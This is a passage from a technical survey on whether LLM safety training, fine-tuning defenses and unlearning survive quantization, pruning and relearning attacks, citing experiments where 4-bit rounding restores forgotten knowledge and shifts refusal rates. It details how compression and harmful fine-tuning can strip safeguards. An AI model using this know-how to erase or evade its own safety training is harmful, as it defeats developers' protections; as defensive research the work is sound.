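The case for transfer to compression is strongest for Vaccine, which trains the model against worst-case shifts of size ρ in its hidden states. Rounding and pruning also shift hidden states, and a shift of the same size in another direction should do less harm than the worst case. But this argument holds only if compression shifts the hidden states by no more than ρ, which the Vaccine experiments didn't measure.

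Booster's flatter harmful loss might help a little under rounding, since a small gradient limits the first-order effect of a change in any direction. But the loss could still be steep in directions the adapter can't reach, and rounding the merged model also moves its weights in those directions. A flat harmful loss also doesn't guarantee a flat refusal loss, since a small change can make refusals less likely without making any particular harmful answer much more likely.

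TAR can make refusals more robust to the attacks it simulates while leaving them sensitive to weight changes that none of those attacks produces. Representation noising and circuit breakers don't train against weight changes, so their objectives don't require the disruption of harmful representations to survive compression.

### How far fine-tuning travels

A long fine-tuning run can move the weights much farther than rounding does, and local flatness offers little protection that far out. Short runs may move them much less. Altaf compared thirteen pairs of released models, each pair taken before and after a stage of training, and measured the change in weights as a fraction of the original weights' norm.

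| Change | Size relative to the weights |
|---|---|
| Preference training or reinforcement learning alone (OLMo 2 1B) | 0.3–0.4% |
| Instruction training alone (OLMo 2 1B) | 9.8% |
| Whole post-training of seven chat models | 1.2–12.7% |
| Extensive retraining for mathematics or code | 89–156% |

By these figures, 4-bit rounding changes the weights as much as many complete post-training runs do, and only extensive retraining changes them much more. None of the thirteen changes was a harmful fine-tuning attack, but a rough calculation suggests that the shortest attacks stay well below 9%. Common optimizers move each weight by about the learning rate per step, so five steps at a rate of 5×10⁻⁵ would move a weight by up to roughly 0.00025, or about 1% of a typical weight of 0.02. An attacker who trains for thousands of steps can move the weights far as well as choose the direction in which they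 move.

### A test with errors of equal size

In November 2026, Kaya tested whether rounding error affects refusal only through its size, as a random change would. The test used Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, all chat models without a fine-tuning defense. The 4-bit versions used plain round-to-nearest quantization in groups of 64 weights. The study doesn't cover pruning or removed knowledge.

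Kaya gave each quantized model and its 16-bit original the same prompts and compared the results prompt by prompt. Another language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked. In the 8-bit version, which served as a control, the wording of most replies changed, and the judge's verdict changed for 3.0–10.1% of prompts. These changes nearly canceled out, so the overall compliance rate did not shift significantly. A changed verdict on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that quantization weakened refusal.

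In the forced start, one of two main tests, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%, an increase of 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). The other two models didn't shift significantly. Kaya also labeled a sample of the replies by hand and found a larger but much less certain increase for Qwen2.5-3B, 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). The automatic judge had missed many replies that began to comply just before the length limit cut them off.

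In the free start, the models responded to 400 jailbreak prompts without any supplied text. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits, a fall of 10.3 points when calculated from the unrounded rates (interval 6.2 to 14.0). The 4-bit model also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. Neither Qwen model's compliance with the jailbreaks changed significantly.

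Kaya then made artificial errors for the two models that had shifted. The mirrored version replaces the rounded weights W + E with W − E, where E is the real rounding error. The shuffled versions rearrange the errors within each group of 64 weights, and the Gaussian versions replace them with random noise. All of these match the real error's size in every row of every matrix. Two more versions use half and double the real error.

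| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

(Positive numbers mean more compliance than at 16 bits.)

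The six random versions produced average shifts of +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, neither significantly different from zero. The real rounding errors produced clearly larger shifts. Kaya concludes that each of these larger shifts depends on the specific pattern of the rounding error, not just its size. The evidence is clearer for Qwen than for Llama. Llama's three shuffled versions alone averaged −4.8 points, almost half the real shift, so some property of the error that shuffling preserves may contribute.

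In the formula at the start of the section, reversing Δ reverses the slope term, g·Δ, but leaves the curvature term unchanged. If curvature alone were responsible, the real and mirrored errors would have the same effect. Instead, their estimated effects have opposite signs, and the shifts grow roughly in proportion to the size of the error. Llama's shift splits into −7.0 points that reverse with the error and −3.3 that don't. The same reasoning applies to compliance rates as to training loss, because it holds for any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. The zero-gradient example therefore omits the slope term, which seems to have the larger effect here. That is unsurprising, since a model that already complied with 45% of the jailbreaks had clearly not been trained to a minimum on those prompts.

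### Why error size predicts so little

The size of the compression error doesn't predict whether a model will refuse more, less or equally often. In Kaya's Llama test, errors of identical size changed compliance by anywhere from −10.3 to +6.5 points. The effect also varied by quantizer. AWQ reproduced the rise in Qwen2.5-3B (+4.8 points) but not the fall in Llama-3.2-3B (+1.0). Q4_K_M, a common format for running models on personal computers, shifted neither significantly. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, had a larger error than plain rounding but left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start rate almost unchanged. Ordinary quality didn't predict the change in compliance either. Half of the real error barely altered how well Llama predicted ordinary text but lowered compliance by 5.8 points.

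One reason is that rounding errors can cancel or add up. *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) gives an example from a convolutional network, in which small groups of weights multiply neighboring inputs. If nine weights each have an error of +0.1 rounding steps and all nine inputs equal x, the output is off by 0.9x rounding steps. With the same inputs, another group can have more than five times the squared error and produce no output error, because its positive and negative errors cancel.

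In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) found the same dependence on pattern in a behavior other than refusal. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a hidden preference for pandas by training it on number sequences from a panda-preferring model, and measured the preference as the extra probability of answering "panda" compared with control models. Of two 4-bit quantizers whose errors differed in size by about 4%, one raised the preference to about 1.3 times its original strength and the other cut it to 0.3 times. Shuffling one quantizer's errors gave results from 0.22 to 1.58 times the original strength. The preference was much more stable across quantizers when the training text mentioned pandas openly. Refusal training is also explicit, so refusals may not vary as much, but Masud and Shefa couldn't rule out that the openly trained models were stable because their weights had changed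 less.

These findings make it hard to predict compression robustness from the size of the disturbances a defense handled in training. They don't rule out a defense that withstands disturbances in every direction up to a sufficient size, but none of the defenses in the table has been shown to do that for disturbances to the weights.

Kaya's study is a narrow basis for general claims. It covers three small models, uses greedy decoding, and limits most replies to 128 tokens. The matched errors include only six random versions for each of two models, and the forced-start result may depend on the opening words and requests used. Random errors had an average effect near zero, but real rounding may still have an average effect across models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) tested eight small models on plain AdvBench requests and estimated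 that 4-bit quantization lowered refusals by 3.6 percentage points overall and raised harmful compliance by 2.6 points.

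## Can rounding erase the safety training itself?

Quantization could also remove a defense altogether. If safety training or a fine-tuning defense changes the weights by amounts that are small compared with the spacing between quantized values, many weights will round to the same value with or without those changes. The strongest evidence comes from unlearning, where 4-bit quantization has brought back knowledge that training had suppressed. There is less evidence about whether quantization undoes refusal training in the same way.

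The argument doesn't apply to simple pruning, which deletes some weights, along with their changes, and leaves the others exactly as they were.

### Changes smaller than the grid step

On a grid with a step of 0.02, a weight of 0.113 rounds to 0.12. If training moves the weight to 0.117, it still rounds to 0.12 and the change is lost, but if training moves it to 0.133, it rounds to 0.14 and the change survives. For the same weights, a 4-bit step is 16 times as large as an 8-bit step, so rounding should erase far more changes at 4 bits.

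Mishra and Mehreen (2026) state this as a formal condition in *QUAIL*. They argue that if unlearning changes most weights by less than half a step, the quantized model will very probably reproduce the forgotten text about as well as the quantized original does. But half a step isn't a true threshold, because whether a weight's rounded value changes also depends on where the weight starts within its cell, the range of values that round to the same grid point. With a step of 0.02, a weight that moves from 0.129 to 0.131 changes by only a tenth of a step, yet its rounded value jumps from 0.12 to 0.14. A weight that moves from 0.111 to 0.129 changes by nine tenths of a step and still rounds to 0.12.

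If weights are spread evenly within their cells, the chance that a change δ carries a weight into the next cell is δ divided by the step s. For a change of 0.004:

chance of crossing = 0.004 / 0.02 = 0.2

average change after rounding = 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004

About one weight in five moves by a full step and the others don't move, so the average change survives intact. Rounding adds noise to it, and the size of the noise relative to the change is

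√(s/δ − 1)

which is 2 in this example. For a single weight, that would drown the change. But each output of a layer adds up thousands of weights multiplied by their inputs. If 4,096 weights all change by 0.004 and every input is 1, the changes add up to about 16, while independent noise adds up to only about 0.5. Training tends to produce changes that reinforce one another in this way on text like the training data. A change smaller than the step can therefore survive rounding, although very small changes may still get lost in the noise.

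### Forgotten knowledge returns at 4 bits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, used two basic methods to train models to forget either a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted text less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats that text as a bad answer and lowers its probability relative to the original model. Both can ruin a model, so Zhang and colleagues also tried to protect its other knowledge by adding to each method either ordinary training on text the model should retain or a penalty for predicting that text differently from the original model.

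The table gives scores on questions about the news articles, based on how closely the model's answers match the correct ones, out of 100.

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 |
| Never trained on the articles | 33.1 | – | 36.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on retained text | 28.9 | 26.9 | 50.1 |
| Gradient ascent, with prediction penalty | 27.1 | 29.0 | 50.9 |
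| NPO, with training on retained text | 46.1 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
| NPO, with prediction penalty | 36.6 | 37.2 | 53.7 |

The unlearned models behaved almost the same at 8 bits as at 16, but at 4 bits they scored nearly as high as the original model did at that precision. Zhang and colleagues report that, across the methods that protect other knowledge, models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. One of the largest increases was in verbatim recall of Harry Potter. For gradient ascent with the prediction penalty, the score was 13.0 at 16 bits, 12.4 at 8 bits and 75.6 at 4 bits, compared with 85.3 for the original model at 4 bits.

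The results barely depended on the quantizer. On the news articles, the second gradient-ascent model scored 50.9 with plain rounding, 49.8 with AWQ and 49.3 with GPTQ. In Kaya's refusal tests, though, the quantizer made a large difference.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the return of unlearned knowledge to the small weight changes that unlearning makes. Three common unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of 10⁻⁵ or lower, while large models are typically pretrained at 10⁻⁴ or higher. Protecting other knowledge also discourages large changes. Scores on the knowledge the model was meant to keep support this explanation. In the gradient-ascent model with the prediction penalty, unlearning lowered this score from 55.2 to 23.1. Rounding to 4 bits raised it to 45.8, close to the quantized original's 48.2. Random damage from rounding would be unlikely to restore both the unwanted and the wanted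 knowledge.

### Erased, or merely fragile?

Mishra and Mehreen measured the weight changes directly in a Llama-2-7B model that had unlearned the news articles through gradient ascent combined with training on retained text. The average change was about 0.00003, and 83% of the weights hadn't changed. The share of weights that fell into the same cell before and after unlearning was 99.2% at 8 bits and rounded to 100% at 4 bits.

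These overlaps don't show that the quantized models behave alike. Even at full precision, 83% of the weights were identical, and the model had still forgotten. The measurement also used one grid for the whole range of weights, with a 4-bit step of 0.268, more than ten times a typical weight of 0.02. Practical quantizers use a separate step for each small group of weights.

Kaya's figures allow a rough estimate for such a grid. Rounding error was about 9% of the weights' norm, which implies a 4-bit step of about 0.006 for a typical weight of 0.02. The weights that changed in Mishra and Mehreen's model moved by about 0.00017 on average. By the formula above, the noise would be about six times the change at 4 bits and about equal to it at 8 bits, which fits the sharp difference between the two precisions.

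It doesn't fully explain why so much knowledge returns at 4 bits, since noise of that size should partly average out over thousands of weights. Perhaps the changed weights were spread unevenly within their cells. Numbers in 16-bit formats are more finely spaced near zero, so tiny updates can change small weights but get rounded away in larger ones. Small weights also lie near the middle of the cell around zero, where a tiny change rarely moves them across a boundary. This is a guess, because Mishra and Mehreen don't report which weights changed.

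Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, suggest instead that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region of weight space, and rounding error pushes it out. When they moved an unlearned model's weights along two random directions, forgetting broke down quickly, while retained knowledge was much more stable.

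Their remedy rounds the most sensitive weights during training, so that forgetting has to work despite the rounding, and updates only the layers that matter most for forgetting. When used with gradient ascent and training on retained text, the remedy lowered the 4-bit score on the news questions from 50.1 to 28.3. That supports the fragility explanation, but training fewer layers may also have made the changes larger.

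A control like Kaya's could help separate the two explanations. If shuffled rounding errors of the same size also brought the knowledge back, forgetting would be fragile in general. If only real rounding brought it back, erasure would be the better explanation. The difference matters for defenses because flattening a model's loss helps against fragility but doesn't stop rounding from erasing small changes.

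Mishra and Mehreen's own remedy, also called QUAIL, tries to keep rounding from undoing unlearning by pushing the unlearned model's outputs away from the original's. It compares the two models' logits, the raw scores from which a model computes token probabilities, on each piece of unwanted text and penalizes any that differ by less than 0.5. This margin is based on an assumed step of 1.0 in the logits rather than the steps used to round the weights, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that any weight will round to a different value. The paper reports that QUAIL preserves forgetting at 4 bits, but its results on news text hardly support this. The score on the forgotten questions was 49.5 without the penalty and between 47.4 and 53.1 with it, depending on the settings.

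### Larger changes to fewer weights

If small changes are the problem, larger ones should survive rounding better. Zhang and colleagues tested this by raising the learning rate to 10⁻⁴ and training only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the unwanted text. For gradient ascent with the prediction penalty, verbatim recall of Harry Potter at 4 bits fell from 75.6 to 16.4. In another version, however, the larger updates reduced accuracy on a test of truthful answers from 35.1% to 0.2% at full precision. They also found the method very sensitive to its settings.

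Low-rank adapters can also make larger changes. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) froze Llama-2-7B, trained adapters at learning rates of 10⁻⁴ or 7 × 10⁻⁴, and merged them into the weights before quantizing. In one Harry Potter unlearning test at 4 bits, a measure of how much the model reveals about its training data improved from −25.7 to −5.9, where zero is ideal. Verbatim recall and knowledge of the books stayed near zero. A low-rank change can therefore be large, and its chance of surviving quantization depends on how far it moves individual weights.

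Some unlearning methods change a model's hidden representations, as representation noising and circuit breakers do, and these unlearning methods have mixed results under quantization. RMU trains a few layers to turn the representations of unwanted text into a random vector. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) moves such representations toward those of prompts the model already declines to answer. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pushes them away from their original state, much as circuit breakers do. The scores in the table measure remaining knowledge out of 100, but they aren't comparable between methods because the tests differ.

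| Method and model | Test | Before quantization | After quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, ICLM-7B | Verbatim recall of Harry Potter | 14.2 | 50.5 |
| LUNAR, Llama2-7B | Facts about invented contracts | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| LUNAR, Gemma-7B | Same | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| LUNAR, Qwen2-7B | Same | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| KUDA, Zephyr-7B | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 28.0 | 27.5 |
| KUDA, Llama-3.1-8B | Same | 26.3 | 25.2 |
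| KUDA, Qwen3-8B | Same | 27.1 | 25.6 |

The RMU model that seemed to fail under quantization in Zhang and colleagues' tests was already broken at full precision, where it scored zero on retained knowledge and wrote highly repetitive text. Quantization raised the retained-knowledge score to 41.8 and made the writing varied again. This shows that rounding can undo a very disruptive change in behavior, but it doesn't show how a well-tuned RMU model would fare.

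LUNAR trains only one matrix in each of a few layers and changes it heavily. It computes the average difference in activations between the questions to forget and a set of reference prompts. These can be harmful requests, which trigger the model's existing refusals, or questions about things that don't exist. It then trains the matrices to shift the activations for questions about the forgotten facts by this difference and to keep the activations for other text the same. The model typically replies that it cannot determine the answer. Quantizing to 8 bits was ineffective as an attack on all three models, and quantizing to 4 bits recovered some forgotten knowledge only in Llama2-7B. Shen and colleagues attribute this resistance to LUNAR's large, concentrated changes. The test measured leaked answers, not refusals, but it suggests that a learned link between certain questions and refusal can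 survive 4-bit quantization.

The KUDA models also recovered no hazardous knowledge at 4 bits, scoring close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49–56% for the original models. Part of the 4-bit result may reflect general damage, since Llama-3.1-8B lost 7.7 points on MMLU. But the 8-bit models kept nearly all their general knowledge and didn't recover the hazardous knowledge either. Both KUDA and RMU train only a few layers, so that alone doesn't explain why KUDA's unlearning survived rounding and RMU's didn't.

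Unlearning methods that leave the weights unchanged avoid this problem, because rounding has no unlearning update to erase. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) steers activations while the model runs, using directions computed from the quantized model itself. The method worked at both 8 and 4 bits. It suits a company that keeps its model private, because anyone who has the weights can leave the steering out.

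### Do the results apply to refusal?

In the closest test of refusal in this research, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to reply that it didn't know the answer to questions about certain famous people. This lowered its score on direct questions from 76.4 to 25.7, but quantizing the model to 4 bits raised the score to 47.3. On questions designed to get around the training, the score fell from 77.7 to 34.2, then rose to 66.9 after quantization. Quantization therefore partly undid the trained refusals. However, these refusals concerned ordinary facts, and the model had originally answered the questions, whereas a defense against harmful fine-tuning may start from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests.

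Ordinary chat training seems to survive rounding better. By the estimate above, the instruction training that Altaf measured in OLMo 2 1B changed the weights by about a third of a 4-bit step, and the preference training changed them by about a hundredth. Yet 4-bit chat models still follow instructions, and the 4-bit AWQ version of Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused most harmful requests in the Q-resafe tests, so rounding doesn't erase every change smaller than a step. Safety learned in a brief final stage of preference training could be more vulnerable, but those tests didn't measure the stages separately.

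The effect of erasing a defense would depend on the model before the defense was added. A model that had undergone unlearning would regain the unwanted knowledge. If the defense had been added to a chat model that already refused harmful requests, the model would still refuse them but lose its resistance to fine-tuning. Testing the 4-bit model on harmful requests could then show normal refusals, and the loss would appear only when someone fine-tuned the model.

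| Defense | Starting model in the main tests | How the defense changes it | What complete erasure would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Booster | Llama2-7B, before safety training | Full course of safety training; low-rank adapters in Booster's tests | Refusals and fine-tuning resistance |
| Representation noising | Chat model that already refuses | All weights, one pass over 10,000 questions | Mainly fine-tuning resistance |
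| Circuit breakers | Chat model that already refuses | Low-rank adapters in layers 0–20, 150 steps | Disruption of harmful replies |
| TAR, refusal version | Chat model that already refuses | All weights, 100 outer steps | Mainly fine-tuning resistance |

Rounding could do the most damage to models trained with Vaccine or Booster, because in those experiments the same weight changes provide both the defense and the refusal training. But that training is also long, at 10,000 steps in one Booster experiment, which gives the changes more time to grow. A developer who applied either method to a model that already refused would risk losing less.

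Circuit breakers and the refusal version of TAR seem most vulnerable to erasure because both train briefly. If TAR's outer loop used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, as many unlearning methods do, 100 steps could move a weight by at most about 0.001, or a sixth of a typical 4-bit step. Most weights would move much less, since successive steps partly cancel. Circuit breakers also use low-rank adapters, but Abitante and colleagues showed that these can produce large changes if the learning rate is high enough. Rounding can erase the adapters' changes only if the developer merges the adapters into the model first.

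It is less clear whether representation noising would survive rounding. Like the unlearning methods that failed at 4 bits, it spreads its changes over the whole model, and its low scores after harmful fine-tuning don't show whether those changes are large enough. A developer could check any of these defenses by quantizing copies of the model from before and after defense training and comparing them. Counting the weights that differ would not be enough, since forgetting at 16 bits survived with 83% of the weights unchanged. The quantized models would also have to go through the same harmful fine-tuning attack.

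## Training methods that aim at robustness to several kinds of weight change

Vaccine, Booster and TAR each train a model against one kind of disturbance. Other researchers have tried to make a model's behavior hold up under many kinds of small weight changes, whether from an attacker or from quantization. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests the same unlearned models under both 4-bit quantization and relearning, so its results compare the two kinds of robustness directly, though only for removed knowledge. Two other studies test refusal under quantization or random noise, but not after harmful fine-tuning. None of these experiments tests pruning.

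### Zeroth-order optimization

Ordinary training finds the gradient by working backward through the network. Zeroth-order optimization estimates it from losses alone. The program draws a random direction u, with one normally distributed number for each weight. It shifts the weights a small distance along u, then the same distance the other way, and compares the two losses:

ĝ = u · [f(w + μu) − f(w − μu)] / 2μ

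Here f is the training loss, w is the vector of weights, and μ is the size of the shift. The optimizer uses ĝ in place of the gradient.

If a model has one weight, w = 2, and its loss is w², the true gradient is 4. With μ = 0.1 and a random draw of u = 1.5, the program compares the losses at 2.15 and 1.85, which are 4.6225 and 3.4225. It divides their difference by 0.2 to get 6, then multiplies by 1.5 to get an estimate of 9. With u = 0.5, the estimate is 1. Every estimate in this example equals 4u², and because u² averages 1, the estimates average 4. With billions of weights, a single estimate is much noisier because a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient.

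For a loss with a more complicated shape, the estimates average to the gradient of a smoothed loss:

f_μ(w) = average over u of f(w + μu)

Zeroth-order training therefore minimizes the average loss in a small cloud of points around the weights. For small μ, this is approximately

f(w) + ½ μ² (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_n)

where the λs are the curvatures in the n directions of weight space. Their sum also determines the average damage from a random weight change, so in theory the method should help most against changes that behave like random noise. An attacker's gradient steps don't.

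### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) prepares for the worst small change to the weights instead of the average one. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied it to unlearning:

minimize over w: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(w + δ) + λ · L_retain(w)

L_forget is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge, and L_retain protects the rest. The inner maximum stands for a relearning attack that can move the weights a distance ρ. As in Vaccine, a straight-line approximation gives the worst shift in closed form:

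δ = ρ · g / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of L_forget. Vaccine applies such a shift to hidden states, while SAM applies it to the weights. To a first approximation, the method adds ρ‖g‖ to the forget loss, so it penalizes a steep slope at the unlearned model. Booster's penalty has nearly the same form but flattens the loss on harmful answers, which in Booster's tests was low. SAM flattens the forget loss where the unwanted text has become unlikely.

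Fan and colleagues also tried randomized smoothing, which averages the forget loss over random Gaussian shifts of the weights. Zeroth-order optimization has the same objective, but they optimized it with ordinary gradients. They used negative preference optimization (NPO) to make Zephyr-7B unlearn hazardous biology, then fine-tuned the model on a few of the forgotten examples. The table gives the percentage of hazardous questions the model answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25%.

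| Unlearning method | Before relearning | 20 examples, one pass | 60 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| NPO with randomized smoothing | 26 | 35 | 59 | 58 |

Adding SAM or smoothing to NPO slowed relearning. SAM worked for longer, as one would expect from training against the worst direction. But 60 examples still brought back most of the unlearned knowledge. General knowledge scores fell slightly, from 44% with NPO alone to 42% with SAM and 41% with smoothing.

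The size of the weight shift SAM uses in training, ρ, limits how well it can protect against rounding. Fan and colleagues used ρ = 0.01 and found that 0.1 interfered with unlearning. If a model has seven billion weights of typical size 0.02, a 4-bit rounding error of 9% has a total length of about 150. That is 15,000 times ρ, but the error is spread over so many directions that its component along any one is typically only about 0.002. Flattening a few steep directions over a distance of 0.01 could therefore remove their share of the damage from a random-looking error, but it would not reduce the combined effect of all the other directions.

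### The same unlearned models under quantization and relearning

Lang and colleagues kept the unlearning loss functions fixed and varied the optimizer. They trained models to forget the Harry Potter books and a set of BBC news articles, the two tasks on which Zhang and colleagues had shown that quantization brings knowledge back. For the relearning attack, they fine-tuned the unlearned model for 100 steps on some of the forgotten text.

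Adam, the usual optimizer, served as the baseline. Two sign-based optimizers, signSGD and signAdam, keep only the sign of each weight's update. A hybrid alternates equal blocks of Adam and zeroth-order steps, ending with a zeroth-order block. Most of the forgetting happens during the Adam steps, and the zeroth-order steps move the weights toward a flatter region of the loss.

The table shows verbatim recall of the forgotten text, out of 100, for models unlearned with NPO. The last column summarizes the relearning results.

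| Optimizer | Books, 16-bit | Books, 4-bit | News, 16-bit | News, 4-bit | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0 | 48.5 | 0.9 | 34.0 | Baseline |
| signSGD | 0 | 15.6 | 2.7 | 29.4 | Only occasionally better than Adam |
| signAdam | 0 | 30.7 | 0.7 | 14.4 | Only occasionally better than Adam |
| Randomized smoothing | 0 | 34.5 | 5.0 | 29.5 | Better than the sign-based optimizers |
| SAM | 0 | 30.0 | 0 | 19.5 | Worse than the hybrid |
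| Zeroth-order | 20.7 | 16.2 | 21.3 | 17.3 | Much better than Adam |
| Hybrid | 0 | 0 | 8.9 | 8.4 | Much better than Adam |

Before unlearning, the 4-bit models scored 85.3 on the books and 34.2 on the news. Quantization therefore almost completely undid the unlearning of the news articles with Adam. Unlearning with Sophia, an optimizer that also uses curvature information, was even less robust to quantization.

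Zeroth-order training leaves recall at about 21 at 16 bits, which for the news articles is about as much forgetting as one could ask. Zhang and colleagues found that models never trained on the forgotten text score 20.8 on the news and 14.3 on the books, since some continuations are easy to guess. The zeroth-order model's main weakness was that it lost knowledge it should have kept. On the books, its retained-knowledge score was 36.6 at 16 bits and 21.1 at 4 bits, while the hybrid scored 54.8 and 38.5.

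With sign-based optimizers, robustness to compression can improve without much gain in resistance to fine-tuning. Lang and colleagues suggest that coarse updates make training tolerant of noise because slightly different weights lead to the same update, but this doesn't explain why the benefit should be limited to quantization. The benefit might instead come from larger weight changes, since signSGD moves every weight by the full learning rate at each step, however small its gradient. Larger changes are more likely to survive rounding, but they don't necessarily flatten the surrounding loss, so an attacker's fine-tuning could still recover the forgotten text. The paper doesn't report the size of the weight changes, which would help test this explanation.

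A further experiment by Lang and colleagues fits this reading. They blended the weights of two models unlearned with different optimizers, in varying proportions. Scores stayed stable across blends of an Adam model and a sign-based model, so the two probably lie in the same basin of the loss, but scores did not stay stable across blends of an Adam model and a zeroth-order model. The zeroth-order optimizer, which helped against both quantization and relearning, had reached a different region of weight space, while the sign-based optimizers, which helped mainly against quantization, had stayed near Adam's solution.

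It is less certain that smoothing caused the improvement. The zeroth-order and hybrid runs used learning rates of 1×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁵, compared with 5×10⁻⁶ to 1×10⁻⁵ for Adam, its compressed-gradient versions, and randomized smoothing. They also ran for up to 1,000 steps, while the others made one pass through the books or five through the news. In separate tests on hazardous biology, they ran for 400 steps, compared with 150 for the others. Zhang and colleagues had already proposed a higher learning rate to keep knowledge from returning after quantization. Some of the hybrid's advantage could therefore come from larger weight changes, and a fair test would give Adam the same learning rates and number of steps.

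Randomized smoothing is a cleaner test because it minimizes the same kind of smoothed loss at Adam's learning rates. It lowered recall after quantization in all four combinations of task and unlearning loss, but by very different amounts. With gradient ascent plus training on retained text, recall of the books after 4-bit quantization fell from 60.5 with Adam to 0.6 with smoothing, while recall of the news barely changed, from 26.2 to 25.9. On the books, smoothing also resisted relearning better than the sign-based optimizers did. A smoother loss can evidently help against both quantization and relearning, but the benefit depends heavily on the task.

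SAM's results are also mixed. Theory suggests that it should do better than randomized smoothing against relearning and worse against rounding error, which looks random. The relearning results of Fan and colleagues agree with the first prediction. After quantization, SAM had lower (better) recall than smoothing in two of the four combinations and higher recall in the other two. With gradient ascent on the news articles, SAM scored 28.3 at 4 bits, slightly worse than Adam. The hybrid did better than SAM in all four combinations, but on that same task it scored 19.0, worse than signAdam's 11.8. In the biology tests, the hybrid also resisted relearning better than SAM, but pure zeroth-order training overtook the hybrid when the attack ran for more epochs.

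The hybrid doesn't take much more time than Adam. In the experiments on books, a run took about 18 to 22 minutes, compared with 15 to 19 for Adam and 31 to 36 for SAM. But the hybrid can lower a model's general ability. When Lang and colleagues used it with RMU to remove hazardous biology knowledge, the average score on three general tests was 48.9, versus 53.4 with Adam. They did not apply any of the optimizers to safety training, which they leave to future work.

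### Refusal after quantization, with and without more safety training

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied zeroth-order optimization to refusal. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refuses most harmful requests, 100 steps of ordinary safety training on 800 examples. They then added ten zeroth-order steps on the same data, trying shifts of 0.0001 to 0.003 per weight. By the earlier estimate, 4-bit rounding moves a typical weight by about 0.002, so shifts in the upper part of this range are about as large as those from rounding.

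The mathematical argument for the extra steps assumes that ordinary training has converged, so the gradient of the safety loss is zero. The gradient of the smoothed loss may still be nonzero, in which case a small enough gradient descent step on that loss reduces the expected damage from random noise. The theorem doesn't give the size of this reduction. Also, 100 steps of training may not be enough to converge.

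The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench in percent, scored by the benchmark's own classifier. The noise column gives the rates after adding Gaussian noise to every weight.

| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations | Weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7 | 21.0 | 25.7 | 16.7 |
| After 100 ordinary steps | 6.7 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| With ten zeroth-order steps on all layers | 6.7 | 6.7 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
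| With ten zeroth-order steps on four selected layers | 7.0 | 9.0 | 12.3 | 10.7 |

Ordinary safety training, with no special provision for rounding, accounts for most of the improvement. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits added 10.3 points to the original model's attack success rate, but only 2.3 points after 100 more steps of this training. Zeroth-order optimization contributed at most the last 2.3 points of the overall fall from 21.0% to 6.7%. Liu and colleagues could have credited it with the whole fall if they had compared their final model only with the original.

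Any test of a fine-tuning defense under compression should compare the defended model with one that received the same amount of ordinary safety training on similar data. Circuit breakers, representation noising and the refusal version of TAR all add training to a chat model that already refuses. If the defended model kept more of its refusals at 4 bits than the original did, the reason might be that it had seen more examples of safe behavior. Liu and colleagues include such a control for the zeroth-order steps. In their comparison, 100 ordinary steps followed by ten zeroth-order ones gave a lower attack success rate, averaged over three ways of judging answers, than 110 ordinary steps did.

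Even so, the gain from the zeroth-order steps may have little to do with flatness. When Liu and colleagues applied them to all layers, the model's prediction of ordinary text and its attack success rate under weight noise barely changed. The method trains against noise, so a flatter loss should have helped there first. Only the quantized results changed noticeably, though results under activation noise improved slightly.

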